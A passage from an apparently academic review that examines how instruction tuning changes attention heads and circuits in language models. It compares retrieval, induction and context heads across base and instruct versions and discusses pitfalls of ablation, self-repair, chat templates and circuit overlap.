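| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | copy-based or query-focused | 64 | 32 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Bayram's two rules | not fixed | – | 0.22 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Bayram's two rules | not fixed | – | 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | sample of 128 questions (query-focused) | 64 | 51–53 | 0.66–0.71 |
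| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | sample of 128 questions (query-focused) | 64 | 50–57 | 0.64–0.80 |

Ablation doesn't show which list is right. When Bayram masked the 87 heads that the first rule found in OLMo-2-7B, accuracy on the needle test fell from 100% to 0%, while masking 87 random heads had no effect. This shows that the list contains heads the model needs, but it could still omit many others. The number of heads the rule found in OLMo-2-7B also varied between 81 and 95, depending on the lengths of text in the test.

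Conversely, ablating different heads can have similar effects. In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues built eight fact-extraction tasks from the annual reports that companies file with US regulators. For each task, they ranked the query-focused heads of three instruct models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, ablated the top heads and measured accuracy on all eight tasks. Within a model, ablating the top heads for one task usually reduced accuracy on the others too.

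The damage from ablating a task's heads in one model explained only 2% to 15% of the variation in another, whereas how easily a task collapsed explained 18% to 59%. Anand and colleagues conclude that the models use different heads but that the same tasks are vulnerable in each. They didn't include base models, so this isn't evidence about tuning. Even so, it suggests that a base model and its instruct version could fail on the same tasks after ablation without using the same heads.

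### How a detector can imitate the effect of tuning

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, changing only the detector and its examples produces two lists of retrieval heads with an overlap of 0.14. Pandere and colleagues counted any overlap below 0.3 as rewiring, so their rule would count this as rewiring even though the model is the same. If one team published a copy-based list for a base model and another published a query-focused list for its instruct version, readers could mistake the same low overlap for evidence that tuning had moved retrieval to new heads.

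Using the same detector for both versions avoids the worst of this problem, but tuning can still change the score without changing the heads, because the copy-based score depends on what the model writes. Suppose that whenever the model writes a token from the needle, a certain head attends to that token in the context. If the base model reproduces a ten-token needle in full, the head scores 1.0. If the instruct model paraphrases and reuses only three of the tokens, the same head scores 0.3. A researcher might think that tuning had weakened the head, when it had only changed the style of the answer.

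The other detectors have similar problems. Attention weights sum to 1, so the tokens a chat template adds can draw attention away from the evidence and lower the query-focused score. The logit-contribution score uses only tests that the model answers correctly, so a base model that fails more often would be scored on a different and probably easier set. This score also rises if tuning makes all the logits larger.

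A researcher could control for most of this by giving both versions the same prompt and supplying the same answer tokens, as in Bayram's second rule. Repeating the detection with new questions would show how much the lists vary by chance. With lists of 64 query-focused heads, an overlap of 0.7 between base and instruct models would not suggest reorganisation, because resampling the questions produces the same figure. An overlap of 0.3 under two different detectors would be good evidence of it.

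Running two detectors on both the base and tuned versions of a model would also show whether tuning makes the detectors agree more or less. Agreement between detectors is one of the five things "more interpretable" can mean, but none of the detector comparisons above include both versions.

### Retrieval heads in base and chat models

Wu and colleagues compared models before and after chat tuning with the same detector. They report a correlation of 0.87 between the retrieval scores of Qwen1.5-14B's heads and those of the same heads in its chat version, and conclude that the two versions typically use the same retrieval heads. They also studied Mistral-7B and its instruct version, but give no correlation for that pair.

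It isn't obvious how many heads a correlation of 0.87 leaves in place. As a rough guide, suppose that 5% of the heads in each version are retrieval heads with a score of 1, and that all the others score 0. If the versions share a fraction $s$ of their retrieval heads, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{s - 0.05}{1 - 0.05}.$$

A correlation of 0.87 then gives $s = 0.88$, which corresponds to a Jaccard overlap of 0.78. This is only an illustration, because real scores vary continuously, but 0.78 falls within the range of head overlaps that Pandere and colleagues found (0.60 to 0.82).

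Other kinds of training changed the scores about as much. The correlation was 0.84 between Llama-2-7B and a version further pretrained to handle longer contexts. It was 0.91 between Mistral-7B and Mixtral, a larger model that probably started from Mistral's weights and has several alternative feed-forward blocks per layer. Between unrelated models it was close to zero, even for Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which have the same number of layers and heads, so the high values aren't just due to retrieval heads tending to occur at similar depths.

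The paper describes these numbers inconsistently, both as Spearman correlations, which compare ranks, and as Pearson correlations, which compare the scores themselves. About half of the heads or more score exactly zero, so a rank correlation depends largely on which heads never copy. A Pearson correlation depends mostly on the few that copy a lot, which makes it more relevant here. Bayram judged a rank correlation meaningless for Qwen2.5-7B, where 86% of heads score zero.

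The comparison covers only verbatim copying. A chat version could keep all its copying heads and still use a new set to answer questions whose wording differs from the text. Wang, Li and colleagues offer some reassurance. They used the query-focused score on models that developers had trained further to process images, sound and video. With the text questions held fixed, they found strong rank correlations with the original models, at least 0.97 for the SALMONN family. That training isn't instruction tuning, but the result suggests that retrieval heads can survive substantial further training and that their stability isn't limited to the copy-based score.

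### Induction heads in four model pairs

Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, compared more pairs but looked at induction heads. They gave each model a sequence of $N$ = 1,000 common tokens twice in a row. If $a_{i,j}$ is a head's attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$, its induction score is

$$I = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{t=1}^{N-1} a_{N+t,\;t+1}.$$

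In the sequence "A B C D E A B C D E", for example, the score measures how much attention the second B sends to the first C. A perfect induction head would score 1.

Bajaj and colleagues also tested whether the models retrieve the following word in practice. Their prompt lists 500 words in random order and then repeats the word from the middle. A model that continues the list from there should give a high probability to the successor, the word that came next the first time. They averaged this probability over 5,000 random orders and used the same prompt for base and instruct models. A model that spread its probability evenly over the 500 words would give each one 0.002.

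| Model | Mean induction score, base | Mean induction score, instruct | Successor's probability, base | Successor's probability, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.0010 | 0.0007 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.0006 | 0.0430 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.0012 | 0.0042 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.0676 | 0.0035 |

(The probabilities come from runs without the single highest-scoring head, the smallest ablation that the paper's tables give for both versions.)

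The mean induction scores change by at most 0.04, and not in a consistent direction. The behaviour changes much more. Mistral's base model most often repeats the current word, while in its instruct version the successor is the most likely output, at about 70 times its base probability. Bajaj and colleagues describe this as a shift from copying to successor retrieval. In Gemma, the successor remains the most likely output, but its probability falls by a factor of 19. The induction scores don't explain either change, since in both models the mean score moves in the opposite direction to the successor's probability.

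There are good reasons to be cautious about the scores themselves. An average of 0.34 over all of Llama's heads means that a typical head puts a third of its attention on one particular token out of more than a thousand. Bajaj and colleagues report similar scores for most heads, whereas other researchers usually find that induction heads are a small minority. Uniformly high scores are also hard to reconcile with how these heads work. To find the token after an earlier occurrence, a head needs information from an earlier layer about what preceded each token. Heads in the first layer have no such input, so they should score close to zero. But if just the 32 heads of Llama's first layer did so, the standard deviation across heads would be at least 0.06, and the paper reports 0.05 for the base model. The published scores may have been rescaled in a way that the formula doesn't include, or they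 may measure something else.

One ablation result also looks odd. In all four base models, the successor has the same probability to five decimal places whether 200 or 300 random heads are removed. That would be very unlikely if the second ablation really removed another 100 heads.

Ranking heads by induction score seems to give some information, at least for smaller ablations. Llama's instruct version can repeat a list of 14 letters after seeing examples of the task. Removing the 50 highest-scoring heads lowered its probability of continuing correctly from one letter to the next from 0.98 to 0.28, compared with 0.90 when random heads were removed. This is reasonable evidence that high-scoring heads help with ordered recall, but the study's average scores are weak evidence on whether tuning changed those heads.

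The shift in Mistral is more credible, because it comes from the output probabilities and doesn't depend on the induction score. One possible cause is that other heads were suppressing successor retrieval before tuning, since the successor also became the favourite in the base model when Bajaj and colleagues removed 100 random heads. However, its probability there was still below 0.001, compared with 0.043 in the instruct version, so removing heads reproduces the change in which word is favoured but not the strength of the preference. The shift is also in only one model out of four, and the instruct version received a prompt very unlike its usual conversations.

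### Which heads retrieve, how strongly and when

"Tuning reorganises retrieval" could mean that different heads do the retrieving, that the same heads do it more or less strongly, or that they do it under different conditions. The evidence is mostly against the first, at least for verbatim copying. The correlation in Qwen1.5-14B is consistent with some heads entering or leaving the list, but not with a largely new set. For answers that require interpretation, the question is still open. The logit-contribution detector is the most suitable tool for answering it, but Gema and colleagues didn't apply the detector to pairs of base and instruct models.

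Much less is known about whether chat tuning changes how strongly these heads retrieve. The correlation of 0.87 can't detect an overall change, because it would be the same if tuning had halved every head's score. Comparing the two versions' average scores on tests with the same answer tokens would be enough to check this. The best available evidence comes from the sycophancy experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, where the effects of the heads that retrieve the answer barely changed, but those prompts were short multiple-choice questions, not long texts.

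The case for reorganisation is strongest for changes in when retrieval happens or when it affects the answer. After tuning, Mistral retrieves the successor where it previously repeated the word, and the repetition priming results suggest that instruct models can attend to an earlier word without using it in the same way. But neither result identifies a head that became active under new conditions. Lin and colleagues' per-token detector could, but they ran it only on instruction-tuned models. If a researcher ran it on the base and tuned versions of a model, with the same prompt and supplied answer, they could compare the active heads token by token. The two versions might share nearly all of their top 100 heads and still use different ones at most steps, which an averaged list would not show.

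## What ablation can show when a base and a tuned model are compared

Whichever detector they use to find heads, researchers usually check that the heads matter by ablating them and measuring the damage. To compare a base model with its tuned version, they ablate heads in both. Greater damage in one version doesn't necessarily mean that the heads matter more there. The other version may show the behaviour so rarely that ablation can't reduce it much, or its other components may compensate for more of the loss. Setting an activation to zero can also be a much larger change in one version than in the other.

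### Removing one head and nothing else

Even in a single model, it's easy to remove the wrong thing. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, describes a mistake in existing ablation code, using GPT-2 small. Each layer of this model has 12 heads, and each head first produces a vector of 64 numbers. The layer joins the 12 vectors end to end and multiplies the result by one large output matrix. If $z_i$ is head $i$'s vector and $W_O^{(i)}$ is the block of 64 rows that multiplies it, the layer adds

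$$\sum_{i=1}^{12} z_i W_O^{(i)}$$

to the residual stream. To ablate head $i$, an experimenter has to set $z_i$ to zero before the multiplication. The faulty code let the layer finish and then set the $i$-th block of 64 numbers in its output to zero. By that point every number in the output is a mixture of all 12 heads, so the code removed a small part of each head and left most of head $i$ in place.

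Huang ran the correct and the faulty ablation on all 144 heads, using a simple copying task. The two sets of effects had a correlation of only 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

Comparing a base model with its tuned version might not expose this mistake. Because tuning starts from the base model's weights, zeroing the same block of the output could well do similar damage in both versions. The two rankings would then overlap strongly even though neither ranks heads.

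Even a correct ablation removes everything a head does, which may be more than the experimenter wants to test. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* therefore uses both patching and ablation. Patching in a head's output from a run without the user's opinion removes only the part that depends on the opinion. Zeroing the head also removes its other functions, so the researchers measured accuracy on the same questions without an opinion too. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, zeroing a single opinion head raises accuracy on questions with a misleading opinion by up to 44 percentage points and lowers accuracy without an opinion by at most 6. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, the figures are 16 and 5.

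When comparing a tuned model with its base model, it matters how much zeroing a head lowers performance on ordinary questions. If tuning gave the head a second function, zeroing it could do more damage after tuning even though its original function hasn't changed.

### Floors, ceilings and controls

Ablation results depend on whether the measure can register the damage. In Huang's copying task, GPT-2 small sees four words, then the first three again, and has to predict the fourth. It is right 99.5% of the time, but the average log-probability of the right word is −0.83, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.44. Zeroing one of the five most important heads lowers the log-probability by 0.41 on average. The probability then falls to about 0.29, which may still be higher than any other word's, so accuracy could miss the damage. On simple addition the model never gives the right answer,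 so accuracy can't fall. Log-probability can register damage on both tasks.

Huang selected the top five heads on half of the copying prompts and measured their effect on the other half, because some heads would rank in the top five even if all the differences between heads were noise. The average effect was 0.41, compared with 0.03 for random heads and 0.05 for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws of either kind reached 0.41.

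So the five heads do matter for copying, but copying may not be their particular job. When Huang subtracted their effect on addition, their advantage over random heads was no longer clear (p = 0.078), and it was weaker still in a rerun with 500 prompts (p = 0.274). Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, so removing them may simply disrupt much of what comes later. (In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, the selected heads did pass this test.)

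A comparison of base and tuned models needs the same check. If the tuned model were more fragile in general, ablating almost any important head would do more damage than in the base model. An experimenter who tested only copying might then conclude that tuning had strengthened the copying heads.

### Context heads before and after tuning

Floor effects matter a great deal for prompts that contradict known facts, because instruct models follow such prompts much less often than base models do, so their rate has less room to fall. Pandere and colleagues replaced the outputs of the five strongest context heads with their averages and measured how far context-following fell. They repeated this with ten random sets of five heads from the upper half of each model. The table gives each change as a percentage of the starting rate.

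| Model | Starting rate | Change, five context heads | Fall as a share of the starting rate | Change, five random heads (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, base | 0.675 | −0.31 | 46% | −0.00 ± 0.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instruct | 0.263 | −0.10 | 38% | −0.01 ± 0.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, base | 0.645 | −0.41 | 64% | −0.03 ± 0.06 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, instruct | 0.220 | −0.12 | 55% | +0.02 ± 0.08 |
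| Gemma-3-4B, base | 0.870 | −0.83 | 95% | +0.00 ± 0.03 |
| Gemma-3-4B, instruct | 0.369 | −0.34 | 92% | +0.00 ± 0.03 |

The starting rates are for terse prompts, so the division only makes sense if the ablations used terse prompts too. Pandere and colleagues don't say outright that they did, but it's very likely. They restrict most of the mechanistic analysis to terse prompts. They also attribute the smaller falls in the instruct models to a floor effect, since these models already rarely follow the context, which is only true for terse prompts.

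The ablation does less than half as much damage in percentage points after tuning. As a share of the starting rate, the damage is almost the same before and after tuning in Gemma, and it differs by 8 or 9 points in the other two families. Rounding in the published changes is too small to explain those differences.

However, a share of the starting rate isn't a neutral scale either. Suppose that ablating the heads lowers the logit of the prompt's answer by 2 on every prompt. This changes the model's choice only where the prompt's answer was ahead by less than 2. If tuning has already put the remembered answer ahead on most prompts, the same loss of 2 changes fewer choices, and how many fewer depends on how close the two answers were. One common way to allow for floors and ceilings is to convert each rate $p$ to log-odds,

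$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

On this scale, ablation causes a fall of 5.1 before tuning and 3.0 after it in Gemma, 1.8 and 0.9 in Qwen, and 1.3 and 0.6 in Llama. Depending on the scale, the effect after tuning is therefore less than half as large as before, about half as large or nearly as large. The average change in the logit difference between the two answers would be a better measure, but Pandere and colleagues report the ablations as changes in the rate.

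Memory heads can appear either more or less important after tuning, depending on how the effect of ablation is measured. Ablating them makes the models follow the context more often, but a model that already does so most of the time has little room to increase. In Gemma, the rate rises by 0.10 in the base model and by 0.25 in the instruct model, which suggests that memory heads became more important. But the base model's rate could rise by only 0.13, while the instruct model's could rise by 0.63. As a share of the possible increase, the rise is 77% before tuning and 40% after it, which suggests that memory heads became less important.

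The random controls help to show that the context heads' effect is real. Random sets moved the rate by −0.03 to +0.02 on average, and the context heads had a larger effect than all ten random sets in every model. With only ten sets, though, the formula Huang uses gives a p-value of 1/11, or about 0.09, for each model. More convincing evidence for Llama and Gemma is that the context heads' effect is many standard deviations from the random average. In Qwen's instruct version, it is less than two. The memory heads had a larger effect than every random set in Qwen and Gemma, but not in either version of Llama.

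Pandere and colleagues ablated the heads on the full set of prompts and held no facts back for testing. This probably matters little for the ranking itself, since Huang's ranking of all 144 heads barely changed between the two halves of the prompts (rank correlation of 0.974).

A bigger concern is that the selection may have worked less well in Llama's instruct version. The index that measures whether a head pulls towards context or memory confirmed the role of all five context heads in the base version, but only three of the five in the instruct version. A worse choice of heads could therefore explain some of Llama's smaller fall after tuning.

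These ablations are good evidence that a few heads are important for context-following in both the base and tuned models, which fits the view that tuning keeps the same heads. But the ablations can't show whether tuning weakened those heads, because the answer depends on the scale.

### When other components compensate

Llama's base version keeps more than half of its context-following after the five context heads are ablated. Other heads may have produced the remainder all along, or they may have taken over after the ablation, an effect called self-repair.

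In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how backup heads compensate for ablated ones in GPT-2 small's circuit for naming the person who receives the drink. When they ablated the three regular name mover heads, the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Looking only at the output would suggest that the name movers hardly matter. Ablating the backups one at a time would make them look unimportant too. Ablating both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

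To find backups, Gong and colleagues measured how much ablating each head changes the model's output, first with the name movers in place and then without them. The heads whose effect grew most were the likely backups. Given a randomly chosen backup and a randomly chosen head that isn't one, this method ranks the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model.

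They also tested whether the backups were responsible for the repair. They ablated the name movers again, but held the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

Self-repair can distort a comparison even if it's present in both versions. If a head contributes $c$ to the logit difference and other components restore a share $\rho$ of the loss, ablating the head lowers the logit difference by

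$$c\,(1-\rho).$$

Suppose a head contributes 2.0 in both models, but after ablation other components restore half of the lost contribution in the base model and a fifth in the instruct model. The measured effect of ablation is then 1.0 in the base model and 1.6 in the instruct model. Tuning would seem to have strengthened the head by 60%, even though the head's contribution is the same. Whether this happens depends on how tuning affects $\rho$.

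### Ablations as doses

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* gives a way to put different ablations on one scale. Its prompts ask whether a statement is true or false, and the statements come in pairs that differ only in the claimed fact. In each of four instruct models, one or two neurons (single units in a feed-forward block) carry more than half of the signal that separates the two answers. Let $a$ be the activation of such a neuron on one statement and $a'$ its activation on the partner statement, with midpoint $m = (a + a')/2$ and contrast $\Delta = a' - a$. Setting the neuron to a value $v$ then amounts to a dose of

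$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}.$$

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged. At 0, the neuron no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at −1 it takes the value it has on the partner statement. A dose above +1 or below −1 pushes the neuron outside the range between its values on the two statements.

The following made-up values show what happens when an experimenter sets the neuron to zero:

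| Version | Activation, true statement | Activation, false statement | Dose from zeroing, true statement | Dose from zeroing, false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3 | 1 | −2 | +2 |
| Tuned, higher baseline | 5 | 3 | −4 | +4 |
| Tuned, larger contrast | 4 | 0 | −1 | +1 |

In the base model, zeroing the neuron pushes its signal beyond full reversal on the true statement and doubles it on the false one, rather than simply removing it. If tuning raised both activations by 2, the neuron would distinguish the statements as well as before, but zeroing it would be twice as large an intervention. If tuning instead widened the gap between the activations, zeroing would leave the false statement's activation unchanged.

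Setting the neuron to the average of the two activations would give a dose of 0 in all three rows. On real data, the average is taken over many statements, so it can be far from the midpoint of a particular pair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* found that this kind of mean ablation gave doses as large as 5.1 on pairs with a small contrast. Using the same dose in both versions of the model, rather than the same replacement value, would remove this source of unfairness.

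The dose scale also changes what self-repair looks like. Let $E_r$ be the amount by which a later unit $r$ supports the right answer. Within the natural range of doses, the study found that it approximately follows a straight line,

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the unit opposes the signal from the first neuron, and the study calls it a counterweight. If $\gamma_r$ is positive, the unit is a relay. For example, a counterweight with $\text{own}_r = 0.5$ and $\gamma_r = -1.5$ contributes −1.0 in the intact model, where the dose is +1, and so opposes the right answer. After ablation, at a dose of 0, it contributes +0.5. On the straight-line account, the unit was already responding to the signal, and the ablation only removed that signal. An experimenter who saw only these two runs might instead think that the unit had switched on to repair the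 damage.

Of the 81 units that the first neurons could influence, 52 were counterweights, 16 were relays and 13 had no reliable slope. The researchers fitted each line to three doses and tested it on two intermediate ones, where the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. This is good evidence of a gradual response, but five doses are too few to rule out a gentle curve. The response levels off at doses beyond −1. The mix of counterweights and relays isn't representative, because the researchers chose units that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity.

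Gong and colleagues describe backup heads as dormant until the primary heads are removed. Their measurements only partly fit this description, since the eight backups already contribute 0.57 in the intact model. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* could test ten heads in the same circuit, and seven of them follow the straight line as counterweights. The paper acknowledges that components elsewhere might switch on only after an ablation.

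This disagreement affects how to compare base and instruct models. If compensation is linear, a few small partial ablations in each model would show how strongly the later units respond. A truly dormant backup would not show up until the experimenter had removed the components it replaces.

### Whether tuning weakens self-repair

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* repeats its experiment on the base version of each model, using only pairs of statements that both versions judge correctly. The same units compensate before and after tuning. To compare how much they compensate, the study divides the units' support for the right answer after the intervention by the margin that the intervention removed.

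| Model | Verdict strength, base | Verdict strength, instruct | Share restored, base | Share restored, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2.0 | 8.4 | not given | not given |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8 | 9.8 | 11–13% | 6–9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2 | 18.9 | 22–27% | 9–10% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.8 | 12.4 | 24–25% | 8–11% |

(Verdict strength is the intact model's total lead for the right answers, in logits.)

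The share falls mainly because the verdict becomes three to seven times as strong, while the compensation grows much less. In Mistral, the verdict grows sevenfold, but one neuron's support for the right answer less than doubles, reaching 1.65 in the base model and 3.00 in the instruct model. Some units in Gemma and Qwen compensate slightly more in the base model. So the instruct models can have as much self-repair as the base models, or more, and still lose a larger part of their verdict when an experimenter disrupts the signal.

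Compensation of this kind seems to bias a comparison of heads only modestly. In the formula above, a restored share of 27% leaves 73% of a component's contribution visible, and a share of 9% leaves 91%. With these values, the most extreme for Qwen, a component of unchanged strength would appear 0.91/0.73 = 1.25 times as strong after tuning. For Gemma the figure is at most 1.08. These estimates are rough, but they suggest a bias too small to explain a doubling, such as the one in the effects of the opinion heads in Llama-3.1-8B.

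The estimate could easily be too low for attention heads. The units in this experiment are mainly neurons, and other components may compensate without promoting any recognisable words. In GPT-2 small, the backup heads hid most of the name movers' contribution, far more than 27%. The experiment also covers only one task with a one-word answer, and many of its doses lie outside the natural range. Gong and colleagues held later heads at their normal outputs. Doing this in both the base and tuned versions of a model would measure repair by heads directly.

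### With or without the chat template

Every ablation is also run on a particular prompt, and it's hard to choose one that is fair to both versions. Pandere and colleagues left out the chat template, as did *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, so both versions received identical tokens. But this input is unusual for the instruct model, which may use a different circuit in conversation. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* kept the template for the instruct model, so its two versions differed in both weights and input.

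Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, separated the effect of tuning from that of the chat template by comparing responses from the base model, the instruct model without its template, and the instruct model with it. He tested eight pairs of models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on prompts that invite a model to talk about itself. Another language model classified the responses.

| Share of responses | Base | Instruct, no template | Instruct, with template |
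|---|---|---|---|
| Deny or limit the model's inner experience or abilities | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Claim feelings or experiences | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |

The change in weights adds 24 percentage points to the rate of denials, and the template adds another 17. For claims of feelings, the change in weights increases the rate but the template reduces it. A researcher would therefore conclude that tuning nearly triples such claims if they left the template out, but almost eliminates them if they used it.

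Maczan also averaged each model's activations in a middle layer, which gives one point per condition. In all eight pairs, the instruct model's point without the template lay between the base model's point and the instruct model's point with the template, on average 38% of the way from the base model. This suggests that without the template, the instruct model is partway between base behaviour and normal use. The figure can't be taken too literally, because the activations come from responses with different wording, and part of the distance may reflect what the models wrote rather than how they processed the prompt.

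There is some evidence that the template mostly changes how strongly an existing mechanism acts. Maczan found a direction in three instruct models that corresponds to denials, and added it to their activations without the template. Denials rose from 52% to 75% in Gemma-2-9B, the same as the rate with the template, and from 33% to 53% in Llama-3.1-8B, where the rate with the template is 52%. The result for Qwen2.5-7B is harder to interpret, because a random direction of the same size also had a large effect when the template was present.

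The template affects other behaviour too. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) asked fourteen models for a metaphor about time. Most answers compared time to a river or a weaver when the models' templates were used, but the answers were far more varied without the templates. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) held the content of maths prompts fixed and found that adding the template lowered accuracy in all six models it tested. A change in accuracy also changes how far an ablation can lower it, so the same head could appear more or less important just because the template moved the model's accuracy nearer to a floor or a ceiling.

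*LLM DNA* (2025) argues for leaving the template out. It compares models' responses to work out which models are related. Its accuracy is 1 to 3% higher without templates, and it concludes that omitting them makes the comparison of base and instruct models fairer. That is reasonable for tracing a model's ancestry, where differences due to the template are a nuisance. The argument is weaker when the aim is to find out what tuning changed, because a format that makes two versions look more alike may also hide some of the changes.

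Using the template also complicates measurements at a single token. Pandere and colleagues' terse prompts stop just before the answer, so the next token shows the model's choice. Given such a prompt in the user's turn, the instruct model might begin its reply with "The" or a remark about the mistake. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* avoids this by supplying the start of the model's reply ("I believe the answer is ("), so the next token has to be an answer letter.

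The same method would work for the prompts that contradict known facts. An experimenter could ablate the context heads in all three of Maczan's conditions and measure the change in the logit difference. In Gemma's instruct version, those heads account for 92% of context-following without the template. If they accounted for much less with the template, the base model's circuit would describe the instruct model only in a format that its users rarely see.

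## How much circuits differ when no tuning has taken place

The chat template is one of many things that can change a circuit while the weights stay the same. Rewording the prompts, drawing a new sample of them or scoring the edges with another method can also change which components rank highest. An overlap of 0.5 between a base model and its instruct version is therefore hard to interpret by itself. If two circuits from the same model typically overlap by 0.95, tuning has probably changed the circuit a lot, but if they typically overlap by 0.5, it may have changed very little.

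### Rewording a task

The most detailed figures for unchanged models come from *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. The researchers wrote 32 variants of four simple tasks and compared variants that differ in one respect. In the task about Mary and John, for example, one variant calls the people "Person X" and "Person Y". For each variant, they scored the edges on 600 prompts with integrated gradients and kept the top 5%. The table gives the average Jaccard overlap between variants.

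| Task | What differs between variants | GPT-2 small | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the recipient | number of people, or an added sentence | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Naming the recipient | word order, or active and passive | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Naming the recipient | names or letters | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Objects in boxes | number of boxes | – | 0.61 | 0.66 |
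| Objects in boxes | position of the queried box | – | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Objects in boxes | letters or colours as labels | – | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Addition | two numbers or three | – | – | 0.36 |
| Addition | wording of the question | – | – | 0.53 |
| Addition | symbols or words | – | – | 0.35 |
| Repeated sequences | length of the pattern to match | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

(A dash means that the model did the task too poorly or that the researchers didn't test it.)

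Two lists of equal length with a Jaccard overlap of $J$ share a fraction $2J/(1+J)$ of their items, so the averages of 0.30 to 0.66 mean that two variants share between 46% and 80% of their top edges. Circuits can also change gradually. When the task is to identify what is in one of eight boxes, Qwen's circuits for neighbouring positions overlap by 0.60 to 0.76, while those for the first and last positions overlap by only 0.41.

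Even the same variant doesn't give the same circuit twice. Circuits from two separate halves of one variant's prompts overlapped by 0.58, so about a quarter of the edges changed with the sample. Chance accounts for almost none of the agreement that remained, because two random sets that each contain a fraction $p$ of the edges overlap by about

$$\frac{p}{2-p},$$

which is 0.026 for $p$ = 0.05.

The base and instruct circuits for anchoring, which also contain the top 5% of edges, overlap by 0.47 to 0.49. That is well within the range for reworded tasks and not far below the 0.58 for a new sample of prompts. But the comparison is too rough to show that tuning changed these circuits less than rewording does. The tasks differ, and 0.58 can't be the right figure for all of them, since circuits for lists of different lengths in the box task overlap by up to 0.84. Owusu and colleagues also gave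 both versions of the model the same prompts, which removes one source of variation. Rerunning their method on an unchanged model with the same prompts should give an overlap of 1.

The overlaps of 0.39 to 0.61 for prompts that contradict known facts are even harder to compare, because Pandere and colleagues kept only 50 edges per model, far less than 1% of the total. Someone would have to measure the effects of rewording and resampling on the same task, in the same models and with the same cut-off, to find out how much difference tuning makes.

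### Testing whether one variant's circuit works on another

The researchers also tested whether circuits transfer between variants. They ran the circuit from variant $i$ on the test prompts of variant $j$ and compared its faithfulness with that of $j$'s own circuit:

$$\Delta_{i\to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j).$$

Here $f(C, D)$ is the faithfulness of circuit $C$ on prompts $D$, so a positive $\Delta$ means that the borrowed circuit does worse.

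With only 200 test prompts, some shortfall could arise by chance, so the researchers estimated a noise floor for each variant. They drew two random samples from the test prompts, with replacement, and measured how much the same circuit's faithfulness differed between them. They repeated this 2,000 times and set the floor at the 95th percentile of the differences. The median floor was 0.056. A transfer counted as a failure if $\Delta$ exceeded the larger of the two variants' floors.

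Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. In one of the largest failures, on the box task, Qwen's circuit for the first position recovered 0.27 of the model's behaviour on the last position, compared with 0.93 for the last position's own circuit. This shortfall of 0.66 is about as large as the worst one between base and instruct versions in the anchoring study (0.63, also in Qwen2.5-7B). A base model's circuit that fails in the instruct version might therefore fail just as badly on a reworded prompt.

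The test is lenient because it counts only shortfalls, so a borrowed circuit passes however far it overshoots. Qwen's circuit for eight boxes scores 1.98 on prompts with two boxes, almost twice the effect it should reproduce, and still counts as a successful transfer. The test may be too strict in another way, because its noise floor reflects variation in the test prompts but not in the prompts used to find the circuit. Some of the failures might therefore also occur between two circuits found for the same variant from different prompts.

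### Overlap and shared function

The transfer results are a good check on whether overlap measures shared function. In Llama, the circuits for adding two numbers and adding three overlap by only 0.36, yet each works as well on the other's prompts as the circuit found on those prompts (0.93 on two numbers and 0.90 on three). The circuits for naming people and naming letters have nearly the same overlap, 0.38, but neither works on the other's prompts. Across all the pairs, the median overlap is 0.54 for those that transfer both ways, 0.55 for those that transfer one way, and 0.45 for the seven that fail both ways.

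Hanna and colleagues found a more extreme case in GPT-2 small. They compared circuits from plain attribution patching with circuits researchers had already found by hand. For the task about Mary and John, the smallest attribution-patching circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-found circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. In a second task, the model is given a sentence about a war that lasted from 1741 to "17" and has to complete the year with a number above 41. The corresponding circuit for that task had a faithfulness of 51%.

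A circuit can contain nearly all the right nodes and still be unfaithful if it lacks a single edge that much of the circuit depends on. On subject–verb agreement, plain attribution patching found a circuit of about 250 edges that was much less faithful than the one found with averaged gradients, even though it overlapped more with the activation-patching circuit. Hanna and colleagues think this was probably because the less faithful circuit lacked the edge from the input embeddings to the first feed-forward block.

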